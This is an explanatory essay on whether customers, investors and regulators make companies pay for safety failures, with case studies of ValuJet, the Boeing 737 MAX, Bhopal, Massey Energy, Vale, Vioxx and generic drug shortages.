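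The evidence that financial pressure makes smaller airlines less safe is stronger than the evidence that crashes often ruin airlines. Rose noted in 1987 that even a failing airline has some reason to stay safe, because most leave the industry through a merger and a crash would lower the price a buyer would pay. Of the 35 airlines in her later study, 11 disappeared before 1986, mostly through mergers.

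### ValuJet

ValuJet is probably the clearest American example of a notorious airline. It started flying from Atlanta in 1993 with old planes, low fares and contractors who did much of its maintenance. It grew very fast and made nearly $70m in 1995, making it one of the most profitable US airlines for its size. In February 1996, an internal FAA report recommended considering whether ValuJet should have to be certified again from scratch, but the FAA did not act on this before the crash.

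On 11 May 1996, a ValuJet DC-9 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor, SabreTech, had packed oxygen generators without the required safety caps, and they ignited in the cargo hold. The NTSB blamed SabreTech, ValuJet's poor supervision of its contractors, and the FAA, which had not required smoke detectors and fire suppression in that type of hold.

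Passengers started to avoid ValuJet, but the FAA's intervention was decisive. After an intensive inspection, ValuJet agreed to stop flying in June. It resumed in September with a much smaller schedule and lost money in both 1996 and 1997. In 1997 its parent company bought the smaller airline AirTran and adopted its name. Southwest Airlines bought AirTran in 2011 for about $1.4bn.

Customers and investors therefore punished ValuJet much more than the average results in the event studies would suggest. Even so, the company survived, and it could drop the name that passengers distrusted. Savage notes that airlines entering the US market in the early 1990s had worse safety records than established airlines, while those entering in the early 1980s did not. He thinks inexperience explains this better than deliberate corner-cutting. ValuJet's rapid growth had been profitable for more than two years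 before the crash revealed its dangers.

### Boeing

Passengers can often choose among several airlines, but airlines that want large jets choose mainly between Boeing and Airbus. In 2011, Boeing launched the 737 MAX to compete with the fuel-efficient Airbus A320neo. It promised airlines that pilots who flew older 737s wouldn't need simulator training, and it had agreed to pay Southwest $1m per plane if Southwest's pilots did. By early 2019, Boeing had about 5,000 orders for the MAX.

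A Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another flown by Ethiopian Airlines crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, software called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Regulators around the world grounded the model, and the FAA did not allow it to fly again until November 2020. In January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, but nobody died. The NTSB found that Boeing had delivered the plane without the four bolts that should have held the panel in place.

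Boeing's shares fell by about 11% in the two trading days after the Ethiopian crash, which wiped around $27bn off its market value. In January 2020 the company estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18bn. Boeing also lost a large share of deliveries to Airbus. The companies' own figures are as follows:

| Year | Boeing deliveries | Airbus deliveries | Boeing's share of the two |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
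| 2018 | 806 | 800 | 50% |
| 2019 | 380 | 863 | 31% |
| 2020 | 157 | 566 | 22% |
| 2021 | 340 | 611 | 36% |
| 2022 | 480 | 661 | 42% |
| 2023 | 528 | 735 | 42% |
| 2024 | 348 | 766 | 31% |
| 2025 | 600 | 793 | 43% |

From 2019 to 2025, Airbus delivered nearly 2,200 more planes than Boeing, but that gap doesn't measure how many customers wanted to leave Boeing. Boeing couldn't deliver the MAX during the grounding, and the pandemic then reduced demand for new planes. In 2024, the FAA stopped Boeing from raising 737 production above 38 a month, and a strike closed its main factories for seven weeks.

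Orders give a better idea of what customers wanted. Airlines and leasing companies cancelled more than 600 orders for the MAX in 2020, although many had little use for new planes during the pandemic. But IAG, the owner of British Airways, signed a letter of intent for 200 in June 2019, three months after the second crash, while the plane was grounded. Ryanair ordered 75 more in December 2020. India's Akasa Air announced an order for 150 less than two weeks after the door-plug failure. In 2025, Boeing won more net orders than Airbus, 1,173 to 889, for the first time since 2018, though some large orders accompanied US trade negotiations.

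Airlines stayed with Boeing mainly because switching would have taken years. At the end of 2025, Airbus had a backlog of around 8,700 planes, or 11 years of work at that year's pace. An airline that cancelled a Boeing order would lose its place in Boeing's queue and join the back of Airbus's, unless it could lease planes or buy someone else's delivery slots. It would also have to retrain pilots and mechanics and stock different parts, which is especially expensive for an airline such as Southwest that flies only 737s. Large buyers also want Boeing to remain strong enough to compete, because otherwise Airbus could charge them more.

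Boeing also had time to recover, because it had thousands of planes on order when its troubles began. This backlog kept most of its future sales in place while it fixed the MAX, and the company could offer discounts and compensation to customers who were thinking of leaving. A restaurant that gives its customers food poisoning, by contrast, may lose most of its bookings within a week. Passengers put little pressure on airlines to switch manufacturers, because many don't know what type of plane they have booked and the airline may change it before departure.

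### What regulators contribute

Much of the punishment in these cases came from regulators. The FAA's inspection stopped ValuJet from flying, and regulators kept new MAX planes out of service for 20 months. The market added to the cost through lost orders and lower share prices, but Boeing's largest losses began when regulators grounded planes that airlines had already bought.

Even before any crash, minimum safety standards protect careful airlines from some competition by limiting how far careless rivals can undercut their fares. Suppose a thorough safety programme costs $30m a year and the law requires $25m of it. A careless airline that obeys the law can save only $5m compared with a careful one. Savage points out that minimum standards also price some passengers out of flying, because the cheapest and least safe flights are no longer offered.

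Airline deregulation shows why it's important to separate the market's effect on safety from the regulator's. Brookings' *Plane Crashes and Public Policy* (2016) explains that before deregulation in 1978, US airlines competed on service, which implicitly included safety, because the government controlled fares and routes. Afterwards they competed mostly on price and convenience, which put pressure on them to cut costs, although they still wanted to protect their brands. Rose found that accidents kept falling after 1978, and that the total was about 30% below its earlier trend. But the FAA kept its power over safety when Congress deregulated fares and routes. Rose attributed most of the long-term improvement to better technology, including jet engines, radar and flight simulators.

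Barnett's comparison of countries also suggests that an airline's surroundings matter more than its individual choices. He found large differences in risk between groups of countries but no significant differences between airlines within each group. If passengers strongly rewarded the safest carriers, some airlines would probably stand out from others in their group. Regulation can't fully explain the differences between groups, because richer countries also tend to have better airports and lower risks of most other kinds.

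Standards only help if the regulator understands what it is approving. The FAA had delegated much of the MAX's certification to Boeing employees, and Boeing did not fully inform the agency how powerful MCAS had become. Airlines and passengers relied on the FAA's approval because they had no practical way to examine the software themselves. In December 2020, Congress tightened the FAA's control over the Boeing employees who certify planes on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

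## Do chemical and mining companies pay for disasters that harm workers and neighbours?

Disasters at chemical plants and mines mostly harm workers and neighbours, who buy little or nothing from the company, whereas plane crashes kill customers. Chemical and mining companies usually sell to other companies, which want a particular grade of solvent, coal or iron ore at a good price. The material goes through several factories before it reaches a shopper as a plastic bottle or a steel pan, and hardly anyone could say which plant or mine it came from.

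A careless producer is therefore unlikely to lose many customers after a disaster, as long as it can still deliver. But it can lose money through wrecked equipment, halted production, compensation, fines and higher insurance premiums. How much of the harm it pays for depends mainly on courts, regulators and insurers.

### What an explosion costs shareholders

*How Does the Stock Market Respond to Chemical Disasters?* (Capelle-Blancard and Laguna, 2010) examined 64 explosions at the chemical plants and refineries of 38 listed companies between 1990 and 2005. About half of the explosions killed or seriously injured someone, and a quarter released toxic chemicals. After adjusting for market movements, the companies' shares fell by an average of 1.3% over two days. As with airlines, the fall probably reflects costs that are hard to insure, such as liability for injuries, environmental penalties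 and tighter regulation.

The average loss was $306m, but losses varied widely, with a standard deviation of $1.8bn. With 64 accidents, the standard error is about $225m, so the average in dollars is much less certain than the average in percent.

Investors reacted more strongly to worse accidents. Each additional death or serious injury was associated with a further loss of $164m in market value (95% confidence interval $86m to $242m), and a toxic release with a further $1bn ($190m to $1.82bn). Six months later, companies that had released toxic chemicals had lost an extra 12% of their value, but the number of casualties no longer made a significant difference. Companies with more past accidents also lost more. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna suggest that investors blame bad luck when a company with a good record has an accident.

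At $164m per casualty, the estimate is far higher than the value economists usually place on preventing a death. For example, Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015) use $6.5m in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*. But victims receive far less than $164m each. The estimate also reflects whatever else tends to go wrong in a deadly explosion, and the sample includes some very large oil companies, for which a small percentage fall in value amounts to billions.

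Still, the comparison suggests that companies bear much of the harm from ordinary explosions. The average explosion killed or seriously injured 2.6 people. Even if we value every injury as highly as a death, that is about $17m of human harm, well below the average fall in market value. The harm from toxic releases is harder to compare, because the study recorded whether a release happened but not how many people it affected.

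The two deadliest accidents in the sample were an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 workers, and one at the AZF fertiliser plant in Toulouse in 2001, which killed 30 people and damaged more than 10,000 homes. Capelle-Blancard and Laguna estimate the loss in the companies' market value at $3bn, or about 3%, in the first days. This didn't threaten the survival of BP or of Total, the French oil company that owned AZF.

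### Union Carbide after Bhopal

In December 1984, more than 40 tons of the poisonous gas methyl isocyanate leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. Estimates of the death toll vary widely. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Indian officials estimate that the leak killed nearly 3,000 people at first and 15,000 later, and permanently disabled 50,000.

Union Carbide's market value fell by 27%, from $3.5bn to $2.5bn, in the month after the Bhopal gas leak, according to a study that Capelle-Blancard and Laguna cite. The Indian government sought $3bn in damages but accepted $470m in February 1989 under an order from India's Supreme Court. The company's shares rose by more than $2, to about $31, on the news, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Union Carbide to Pay India Gas Victims $470 Million*, so investors had evidently feared a larger settlement.

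According to a summary by UNEP, the United Nations' environment agency, the court had considered an earlier Indian ruling that larger companies should pay higher damages, to deter them. But the $470m settlement was less than 6% of Union Carbide's 1988 sales, and the company had already set money aside and had insurance. Los Angeles Times' *Union Carbide Corp* (1989) reported that the settlement reduced 1988 profit by only $58m after tax. Profit still nearly tripled, to $662m.

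The Los Angeles Times' *Bhopal a Hard Lesson in Value of Safety Rules* estimated that the Bhopal settlement came to about $12,000 for each of the 38,300 people who died or were seriously injured. Damages based on American incomes, at about $1m per victim, would have totalled $38bn and bankrupted Union Carbide. By that standard, the company and its insurers paid for about 1.2% of the harm. Whether the leak bankrupted the company or only slightly reduced its profits could therefore depend on which country's incomes were used to set damages.

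A takeover bid did more to shrink Union Carbide. GAF, a smaller chemical company run by Samuel Heyman, bought Union Carbide shares at an average of $51 and launched a bid in December 1985, eventually offering $78 a share. Union Carbide fought off the bid by borrowing heavily to buy back its own shares at $85, which left it with $4.1bn of long-term debt. It also put its consumer brands, including Eveready batteries and Glad bags, up for sale. These brands had brought in 20% of its sales in 1984. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the company's plan would leave it a third smaller, with 25,000 fewer employees.

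The Christian Science Monitor's *Outlook for Bhopal settlement gives Carbide sounder footing* reported that analysts expected the takeover attempt to do more lasting damage than Bhopal. The leak had made Union Carbide cheaper to buy by lowering its share price. But corporate raiders were trying to break up many large American companies in the 1980s, and Heyman seems to have thought Union Carbide's businesses were valuable, since he raised his offers.

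Union Carbide stayed independent until Dow Chemical bought it in 2001, more than 16 years after Bhopal, the deadliest industrial accident in history. CNNfn's *Dow buying Union Carbide* (1999) put the price at about $11.6bn in stock and debt and described the deal as part of a wave of mergers among chemical companies. West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *December 3, 1984* calls Bhopal "the beginning of the end" for Union Carbide, which is plausible because the company never regained its former size. But its shareholders received a good price, and the company survived by the Oregon study's definition, which allows for a change of owner.

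### Sharing a reputation with careless rivals

Bhopal also hurt chemical companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, according to King and Lenox in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. In the industry's own polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

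Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, compare a shared reputation to a common pasture or fishery, which any one user can damage for everyone. They measured the damage using share prices. After an accident that injured an average number of employees (3.5), the responsible company's shares fell by about 1.4%, and those of other chemical companies with plants in the same line of business fell by about 0.15%. If an employee died, the responsible company's shares fell a further 2.6% and the others' a further 0.83%.

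When a company has an accident that injures people, ten rivals of its size together lose about as much as it does. When an accident kills someone, five such rivals together lose more than the company does. The company has no reason to count its rivals' losses when it decides how much to spend on safety.

The incentive is even weaker for measures that mainly improve the industry's image. Suppose 50 companies of equal size share a reputation, and one could spend $10m to raise the value of the whole industry by $100m. Its share of the gain would be $2m, so it would lose $8m. Each of its rivals would gain $2m without spending anything, which economists call free-riding.

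Barnett and King found that before Bhopal, a typical accident cut the value of other companies in the same line of business by about 0.3%. The loss rose to about 1.1% after Bhopal and became negligible after 1989, when the industry started a safety programme called Responsible Care. The public may also have been forgetting Bhopal by then. Barnett and King tested for this and found no significant fading over time, but it's hard to separate the effect of gradual forgetting from that of a programme that began on a particular date.

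### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, made Responsible Care a condition of membership. Its roughly 180 members, which produced most of the industry's output, had to follow more than 100 practices in areas such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. The programme set no targets for preventing pollution or accidents, and each company assessed its own progress every year. A board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". By the late 1990s the association had not expelled any member for falling short.

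King and Lenox tested whether the programme reduced toxic emissions, adjusting for each plant's size and line of business and weighting chemicals by toxicity. Companies that polluted more than similar companies were more likely to be members. Between 1990 and 1996, members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in a simple comparison, but the difference was no longer significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies.

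Later work found a worse result for pollution but a better one for accidents. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants, while the average plant was cutting its pollution by 4% a year. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimated that membership cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants.

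The estimated reduction in accidents depends heavily on the method. Members' plants had more serious accidents than other plants, at 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, but this could be because companies with dangerous plants were more likely to join. To account for this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used a rule that forced some companies to reduce certain air pollutants. Joining meant less extra work for these companies, since they had to do part of it anyway, and the researchers argue that the rule had no direct effect on accidents. When they instead matched members' plants with similar plants outside the programme, the reduction was only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 30%. According to slides for their paper, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, the larger estimate, based on the rule, was significant only at the 10% level, and there was no clear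 effect on fatal accidents.

A modest fall in accidents therefore seems likely, but there is no sign that the programme reduced pollution. The slides give a good explanation for the difference. Accidents cost a company money through liability and insurance, and managers can prevent many of them cheaply by focusing more on safety. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment, and many of the chemicals in the data were unregulated, so companies gained little by releasing less of them. Companies apparently followed the parts of the programme that saved them money and neglected those that mostly benefited other people.

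The programme may still have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found that accidents at member companies did less harm to other companies' shares after the programme began, perhaps because members talked more openly with neighbours and officials. Non-members benefited as much as members did, which encourages free-riding. Since 2005, members have had to get independent third-party certification, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*.

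### Coal mines after a disaster nearby

Coal companies also seem to become more careful when they expect accidents to cost them more. Gowrisankaran and colleagues studied American underground coal mines after a disaster that killed at least five people at another mine in the same state. In the second year after the disaster, these mines produced 11% less coal per hour of work and had 18% fewer of the less serious accidents. Deaths fell by 80%, but they had already been unusually low in some quarters before the disasters, so the true effect is probably smaller.

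Inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the federal regulator, did not visit these mines more often. The number of managers and supervisors in the state's coal industry rose by more than 40%, although this figure is based on only four disasters. Gowrisankaran and colleagues think owners hired them to prevent accidents because they expected the public and the courts to treat the next accident more harshly.

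The extra safety cost $4.84 per hour worked in lost output, while the fall in accidents was worth $1.93. Nearly 90% of that benefit came from the fall in deaths, which was uncertain. The improvement in accidents also faded over time. Mines in the state were no more likely to close, so owners could evidently bear the cost for a while. But this kind of caution gives an advantage to mines in other states, where owners haven't had the same scare.

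After an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia in 2010, Congress tried to draw investors' attention to mine safety by requiring mining companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety violations in their financial reports. The Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) already published this information on its website, but few investors looked there, and adding up the records for all of a company's mines took some work.

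Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, compared mines whose owners had to follow the new reporting rule with other mines. Safety citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% at the covered mines. Productivity also fell, which raised labour costs by about 0.9% of revenue. The rule probably caused these changes, because the two groups of mines had followed similar trends for the previous ten years and had responded alike to a 2006 safety law that applied to both.

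Companies also had to quickly announce any danger serious enough for an inspector to order workers out of part of a mine. Their shares fell by an average of 0.41% after these announcements. Mutual funds sold some of their holdings, especially funds that promise to invest responsibly. According to Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mutual funds' ownership fell more than twice as much when companies announced the orders as when the orders appeared only on MSHA's website.

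Gilje and Wittry, in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, found that American coal mines became much less safe when listed companies owned them, mainly where productivity rose most. They suggest this is because shareholders can't easily see what managers are doing, and because private owners often have closer ties to the local community. Better disclosure could help shareholders monitor managers, but it wouldn't give shareholders local ties.

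### Massey Energy

Massey Energy owned Upper Big Branch. MSHA concluded that Massey had let explosive coal dust build up in the mine and had kept two sets of records, which hid some hazards from inspectors. It fined the company $10.8m, the largest penalty in the agency's history. Massey's shares fell from about $54 just before the explosion to less than $30 by July 2010, although other coal companies' shares also fell in those months.

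In January 2011, a rival, Alpha Natural Resources, agreed to buy Massey for about $7.1bn, or $69 a share. Alpha wanted Massey's reserves of steelmaking coal, which was selling at high prices. At the agreed price, shares held since the day of the explosion had gained about a quarter in less than ten months.

That December, Alpha agreed to a $210m settlement with the US government that spared Massey from prosecution as a company. The money covered fines, safety improvements, research and $1.5m for each victim's family. At $6.5m per life, the 29 deaths amount to a loss of about $190m, so the settlement roughly matched the human harm by this measure, unlike at Bhopal. But the settlement was only about 3% of what Alpha had offered for Massey. Massey's former chief executive, Donald Blankenship, received a one-year prison sentence in 2016 for conspiring to violate safety rules.

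Alpha went bankrupt in August 2015. It had borrowed heavily to buy Massey, and coal prices had since collapsed. Peabody and Arch, two of its largest rivals, went bankrupt within a year. Falling prices were therefore a much greater threat to American coal companies than the cost of a disaster. Alpha's lenders formed Contura Energy to take over its best mines. Contura merged with the rest of Alpha in 2018 and renamed itself Alpha Metallurgical Resources in 2021.

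### Vale

The Brazilian company Vale is one of the world's largest iron ore producers. In November 2015, a dam holding wet mining waste collapsed near the town of Mariana, killing 19 people and polluting hundreds of kilometres of river. The dam belonged to Samarco, which Vale owned jointly with the Australian company BHP. A new chief executive took over Vale in 2017 with the motto "Mariana never again". In January 2019, a dam that Vale owned outright collapsed at Brumadinho, killing 270 people, most of whom worked for Vale or its contractors.

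Vale's shares fell by 24.5% on the next trading day in São Paulo, cutting its market value by about $19bn. The disaster cost Vale $7.4bn in 2019, when it made a loss of $1.7bn. In 2021, it agreed to pay 37.7bn reais (about $7bn) to repair the damage and compensate the region. It also paid $55.9m in 2023 to settle the SEC's claim that it had misled investors about the safety of its dams.

These are far larger sums than Massey or Union Carbide paid, yet Vale recovered quickly. Its shares were worth about 56 reais before the collapse and more than 80 by the end of 2020. In 2021 it made a profit of $22.4bn, more than the market value it lost on the first day of trading after the collapse.

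The disaster itself contributed to Vale's recovery. Vale and the Brazilian authorities shut down other mines and dams that might be unsafe, and Vale's iron ore output fell from 385 million tonnes in 2018 to 302 million in 2019. Steelmakers couldn't easily replace so much ore, so the price rose from about $75 a tonne before the collapse to more than $120 by July. Vale earned more on each tonne it sold, but its rivals gained even more because they received the higher price without closing mines. Rio Tinto overtook Vale as the largest producer. Vale lost market share because it couldn't produce as much, not because buyers objected to its safety record. Its output had recovered to 336 million tonnes by 2025.

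In October 2024, nearly nine years after the Mariana dam collapse, Samarco, Vale and BHP agreed to a settlement worth 170bn reais, or about $30bn. This included 38bn reais they had already spent, and they will pay much of the rest over 20 years. Vale was still an independent listed company at the end of 2025.

The collapse hurt Samarco much more than its owners, Vale and BHP. Samarco's only mining complex stayed shut for five years, and in 2021 the company asked a court for protection from its creditors. Vale and BHP had income from many other mines, and they used their own money to keep Samarco in business.

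## Do drug buyers pay for safe medicines and reliable factories?

People who take medicines risk their own health, unlike a steelmaker that buys ore from a mine with an unsafe dam, so they have good reason to care whether the manufacturer is careful. How much this helps a careful manufacturer depends on the kind of drug it sells. A branded drug usually has a patent, so its maker can charge a high price and loses a valuable product if something goes wrong. Once the patent expires, rivals can sell generic copies, which compete mainly on price. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses both kinds. Generics make up about 90% of US prescriptions (Roy, 2026, *FDA to Expand Prescription Drug Testing After ProPublica Revealed Safety Concerns*).

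### What a recall costs the maker of a branded drug

Jarrell and Peltzman's *The Impact of Product Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) measured how share prices moved when companies recalled drugs and cars. Shareholders lost far more than it cost to collect and destroy or repair the faulty products, and rivals' shareholders lost money too. This suggests that markets punish unsafe products heavily. Hoffer, Pruitt and Reilly (1988) re-examined the car recalls and found little sign of significant losses, but they didn't retest the drug recalls.

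It's less clear why rivals lose value. Their shares could fall because patients lose faith in medicines generally, or because investors expect costly new government rules for the whole industry. Dranove and Olsen (1994), in *The Economic Side Effects of Dangerous Drug Announcements*, tried to separate these explanations by studying drugs recalled worldwide shortly before the US Congress tightened its drug laws in 1962. News of dangerous side effects lowered the share prices of both the drug's maker and the industry. But other drugs sold as well as before, so patients had not lost faith in them, and European companies that did little business in the United States lost no value. Both results fit with investors expecting stricter American testing rules.

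Dranove and Olsen found that by the 1970s and 1980s, when those rules were in place, only the recalling company lost value. This conflicts with Jarrell and Peltzman's finding, which covers some of the same years, that rivals lost value too. If Dranove and Olsen are right, the market does more to encourage safety than industry-wide losses would suggest, because a careful company gains ground only if its careless rival loses more than it does. Meeting that condition was a problem for chemical companies after Bhopal.

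Still, investors may be reacting more to lost sales than to carelessness. *Wealth effect of drug withdrawals on firms and their competitors* (2002) reports that shareholders lost more when a company abandoned a drug in late clinical trials than when it withdrew one already on sale. A drug on sale has usually reached many more patients, so shareholders' losses don't seem to rise with the harm to patients. The losses were also smaller when patients could switch to a substitute, perhaps because such drugs earned less.

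Managers can also be tempted to delay an announcement that triggers a penalty. Kim (2023) found in *Short-termism, Bad News Disclosure, and Public Health* that drug companies under more short-term pressure from investors took longer to recall drugs after reports of harm, even compared with companies under less pressure that sold the same drug. The companies under more pressure also had 10% to 48% more reports of harmful reactions.

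### Merck and Vioxx

Companies withdrew 14 prescription drugs from the US market between 1996 and the mid-2000s, according to FDA figures in Zhang (2006), *The Financial and Market Impact of Catastrophic Product Failure*. The best known is Vioxx, a painkiller that Merck launched in 1999 as gentler on the stomach than older drugs. In a trial published the next year, patients taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart. By 2003, Vioxx brought in $2.5bn a year, about 11% of Merck's sales.

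Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after another trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. The company's shares fell by 27% that day, cutting its market value by about $27bn. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85bn to settle most of the roughly 27,000 American lawsuits over the drug. In 2011 it pleaded guilty to promoting Vioxx for a use the FDA had not yet approved, and paid another $950m.

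These sums are small compared with some estimates of the harm. David Graham, a safety scientist at the FDA, told the Senate in 2004 that Vioxx had probably caused at least 88,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States, and that 30–40% of these patients had died. The low end of both figures gives about 26,000 deaths. At $6.5m per life, the value used in the study of coal mines, that is a loss of about $172bn. The settlement was less than 3% of this loss. The first-day fall in Merck's value was equal to about 16% of it, and much of that fall reflected the loss of a profitable product. Graham's estimate is disputed, but even with a tenth as many deaths, the harm would be more than three times the settlement.

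Merck recovered fairly quickly. Its shares were at about $45 before the withdrawal and ended 2007 at $58. Its later growth suggests that a company can outgrow a drug disaster if it has one valuable new drug. In 2009 Merck bought a rival, Schering-Plough, whose laboratories had an experimental cancer drug that Merck later sold as Keytruda. Merck's annual sales grew from $23bn in 2004 to $64bn in 2024, when Keytruda accounted for nearly half of them.

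### Johnson & Johnson and Tylenol

People often cite Johnson & Johnson's response to the 1982 Tylenol poisonings as proof that putting safety first pays. Seven people in the Chicago area died after someone put cyanide into Tylenol capsules, apparently after the bottles reached shops. Johnson & Johnson recalled about 31 million bottles, worth more than $100m at retail prices, and soon relaunched the painkiller in triple-sealed packaging. Tylenol's share of the US market for non-prescription painkillers fell from about 35% to 8%, then recovered to about 30% within a year.

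The recall was expensive and probably helped to save the brand. But the poisoner was an outsider and Johnson & Johnson's factories were not at fault, so the case doesn't show how customers treat a company whose own safety fails. The remedy was also unusually easy to see. Shoppers could check the seals before buying a bottle, but they can't check how well a factory cleans its tanks.

Johnson & Johnson's own factories had quality problems in 2009 and 2010. Its subsidiary McNeil recalled Tylenol and other medicines several times, in some cases because children's liquid medicines might contain metal particles, and closed a plant in Pennsylvania. Johnson & Johnson put the lost sales at about $900m in 2010, or 1.5% of its sales that year. Some of those sales were lost because the medicines were unavailable, so the figure overstates the sales lost because customers chose to stop buying. McNeil pleaded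 guilty to a criminal charge in 2015 and paid $25m.

### Why generic drug buyers don't reward good factories

When the FDA approves a generic drug, it judges that the drug will work like the original, and pharmacists can usually give patients whichever version is cheapest. This saves patients and insurers a lot of money, but it also makes it hard for a manufacturer to charge more for its version, even if its factory is much less likely to contaminate a batch or break down.

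Buyers also know little about the factories. According to an FDA-led task force's report, *Drug Shortages* (2019), companies often treat supply chain details as trade secrets, so a hospital may not know which plant made the drug it's buying. FDA inspectors check whether a plant meets the legal minimum, called Current Good Manufacturing Practice, but don't measure how far the plant exceeds it.

Most US hospitals buy through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate for many hospitals. By 2018, the four largest had about 90% of the US market for medical supplies. Manufacturers told the FDA that some contracts let a purchasing group end the contract if another company offers a lower price. Contracts may also penalise a manufacturer that fails to deliver, but the FDA found these clauses generally weak.

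Under these conditions, a company that improves its factory may never recover the cost. Modernising a plant can cost more than $100m. Suppose an upgrade costs $100m and the plant makes 20 million injections a year. Spread over ten years, the upgrade adds 50 cents to the cost of each injection, before interest. A typical injectable drug in the FDA's analysis sold for about $11. If a rival with an ageing plant offers the same drug for 20 cents less, the company that upgraded has to cut its price or risk losing the contract.

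Economists at the FDA studied 163 drugs that went into shortage between 2013 and 2017. The typical drug had been on the market for almost 35 years, and 63% were injectables. In 62% of cases, the shortage followed a manufacturing or quality problem. *An Update on CDER's Quality Management Maturity Program* (Twum, 2026) gives a lower share of 42% for new shortages in 2022–24 and attributes another 32% to surges in demand. Shortages remain common, with 227 reported in the second quarter of 2026 (Jeffries, 2026, *5 new drugs in shortage*).

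In many industries, a reliable company would profit from a rival's breakdown, as Rio Tinto did when ore prices rose after Vale's dam collapsed. Generic drug makers often don't get this reward. The FDA economists found sustained price increases for only 18% of the drugs that went into shortage. Drug factories also typically run at more than 80% of capacity, so a careful company has little room to sell more while its rival is closed. It may do better to use its equipment for a more profitable drug. In June 2019, companies were selling only 39% of the generic products they were approved to sell. If careful companies are more likely to leave because their costs are higher, the market selects for less reliable factories.

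The purchasing group pays for only a small part of the harm when supplies run out. Hospitals spend an estimated $359m a year on staff time to manage shortages and $200m on substitute drugs. Patients may get a worse drug or wait for treatment. In a 2017 survey of nearly 300 pharmacy managers and buyers, 71% said shortages had, in the previous six months, sometimes kept them from giving patients the recommended drug or treatment.

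There is some evidence that paying manufacturers more makes drug supplies more reliable. The economist Ali Yurukoglu studied a change that reduced what Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid for injectable drugs. He concluded that the earlier, higher payments had encouraged manufacturers to invest in maintenance or capacity, or had drawn more manufacturers into the market. He could not say whether fewer shortages were worth the extra money. Colvill (2026) told a Senate committee that payment rules still push hospitals towards the lowest short-term cost, and proposed that Medicare reward reliable supply.

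Purchasing groups do punish some failures. After a recall, they buy about 60% less of the recalled drug, and the effect can last up to a decade. But they hardly react when a factory fails an inspection. Their contracts suggest that they would pay about 2% more for each 10% reduction in the chance of a future recall, which is 22 cents on an $11 injection. At that rate, the 50-cent upgrade would pay for itself if it cut the chance of a recall by nearly a quarter and buyers recognised the improvement.

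The FDA therefore seems to go too far in concluding that manufacturers with good quality systems get no premium. But the premium depends on a company's record, and recalls are rare enough that a newly improved factory may look the same as a neglected one for years. Some hospitals have tried another approach through Civica, a non-profit company that US health systems founded in 2018. Civica asks its members to commit to buying set amounts for several years, so that its suppliers can count on the income.

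### When the regulator needs the factory

A regulator can force a bad factory to close, but closing it may leave patients without a drug they need. In *Economic and Technological Drivers of Generic Sterile Injectable Drug Shortages* (2013), Janet Woodcock, then head of the FDA's drug centre, and the economist Marta Wosińska argued that the basic fault lies in "the inability of the market to observe and reward quality". They added that the FDA further weakens the incentive to maintain quality when it relaxes its rules to avoid a shortage, because manufacturers learn that they can take more risks.

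*Threat in Your Medicine Cabinet* (Hwang et al., 2025) found that in a dozen years the FDA made exceptions for at least 22 foreign factories that had broken its standards. Inspectors described a "cascade of failure" at one plant in 2022. The FDA banned the plant's products from the United States, then exempted more than 20 of its drugs.

The FDA is trying to avoid shortages like that of the cancer drug cisplatin. In late 2022, its inspectors visited an Indian plant where Intas Pharmaceuticals made about half of the US supply. They found bags of shredded quality records and learned that an employee had poured acid on some of the documents. Intas stopped production. By May 2023, 70% of 27 surveyed cancer centres were short of cisplatin, and the FDA had to arrange imports from a Chinese manufacturer it had not approved to sell the drug in the United States. Intas later restarted production and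 kept supplying American hospitals, which, like Boeing's customers, had few other suppliers to choose from.

### An attempt to make factory quality visible

Woodcock and Wosińska suggested giving buyers a measure of manufacturing quality, like the hygiene grades that restaurants display, according to GaBI Online's *Drug shortages linked to quality control costs*. They accepted that buyers would still decide how much quality was worth to them. The FDA's 2019 task force similarly proposed a rating for each factory, which manufacturers could choose to publish and purchasing groups could demand in their contracts. A company with a good rating could then charge more or win more business.

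The result is the Quality Management Maturity programme. In 2020–22, contractors tested the idea at seven US plants that made finished drugs and eight foreign plants that made active ingredients. FDA staff then wrote their own assessment, which covers management commitment, planning for disruptions, quality systems, technical skill and how far employees feel able to raise problems. The assessment comes close to measuring safety culture. Three assessors spend up to five days interviewing people at a plant and checking examples. A plant gets the lowest of five levels for risk management, for instance, if its managers ignore risk when making decisions.

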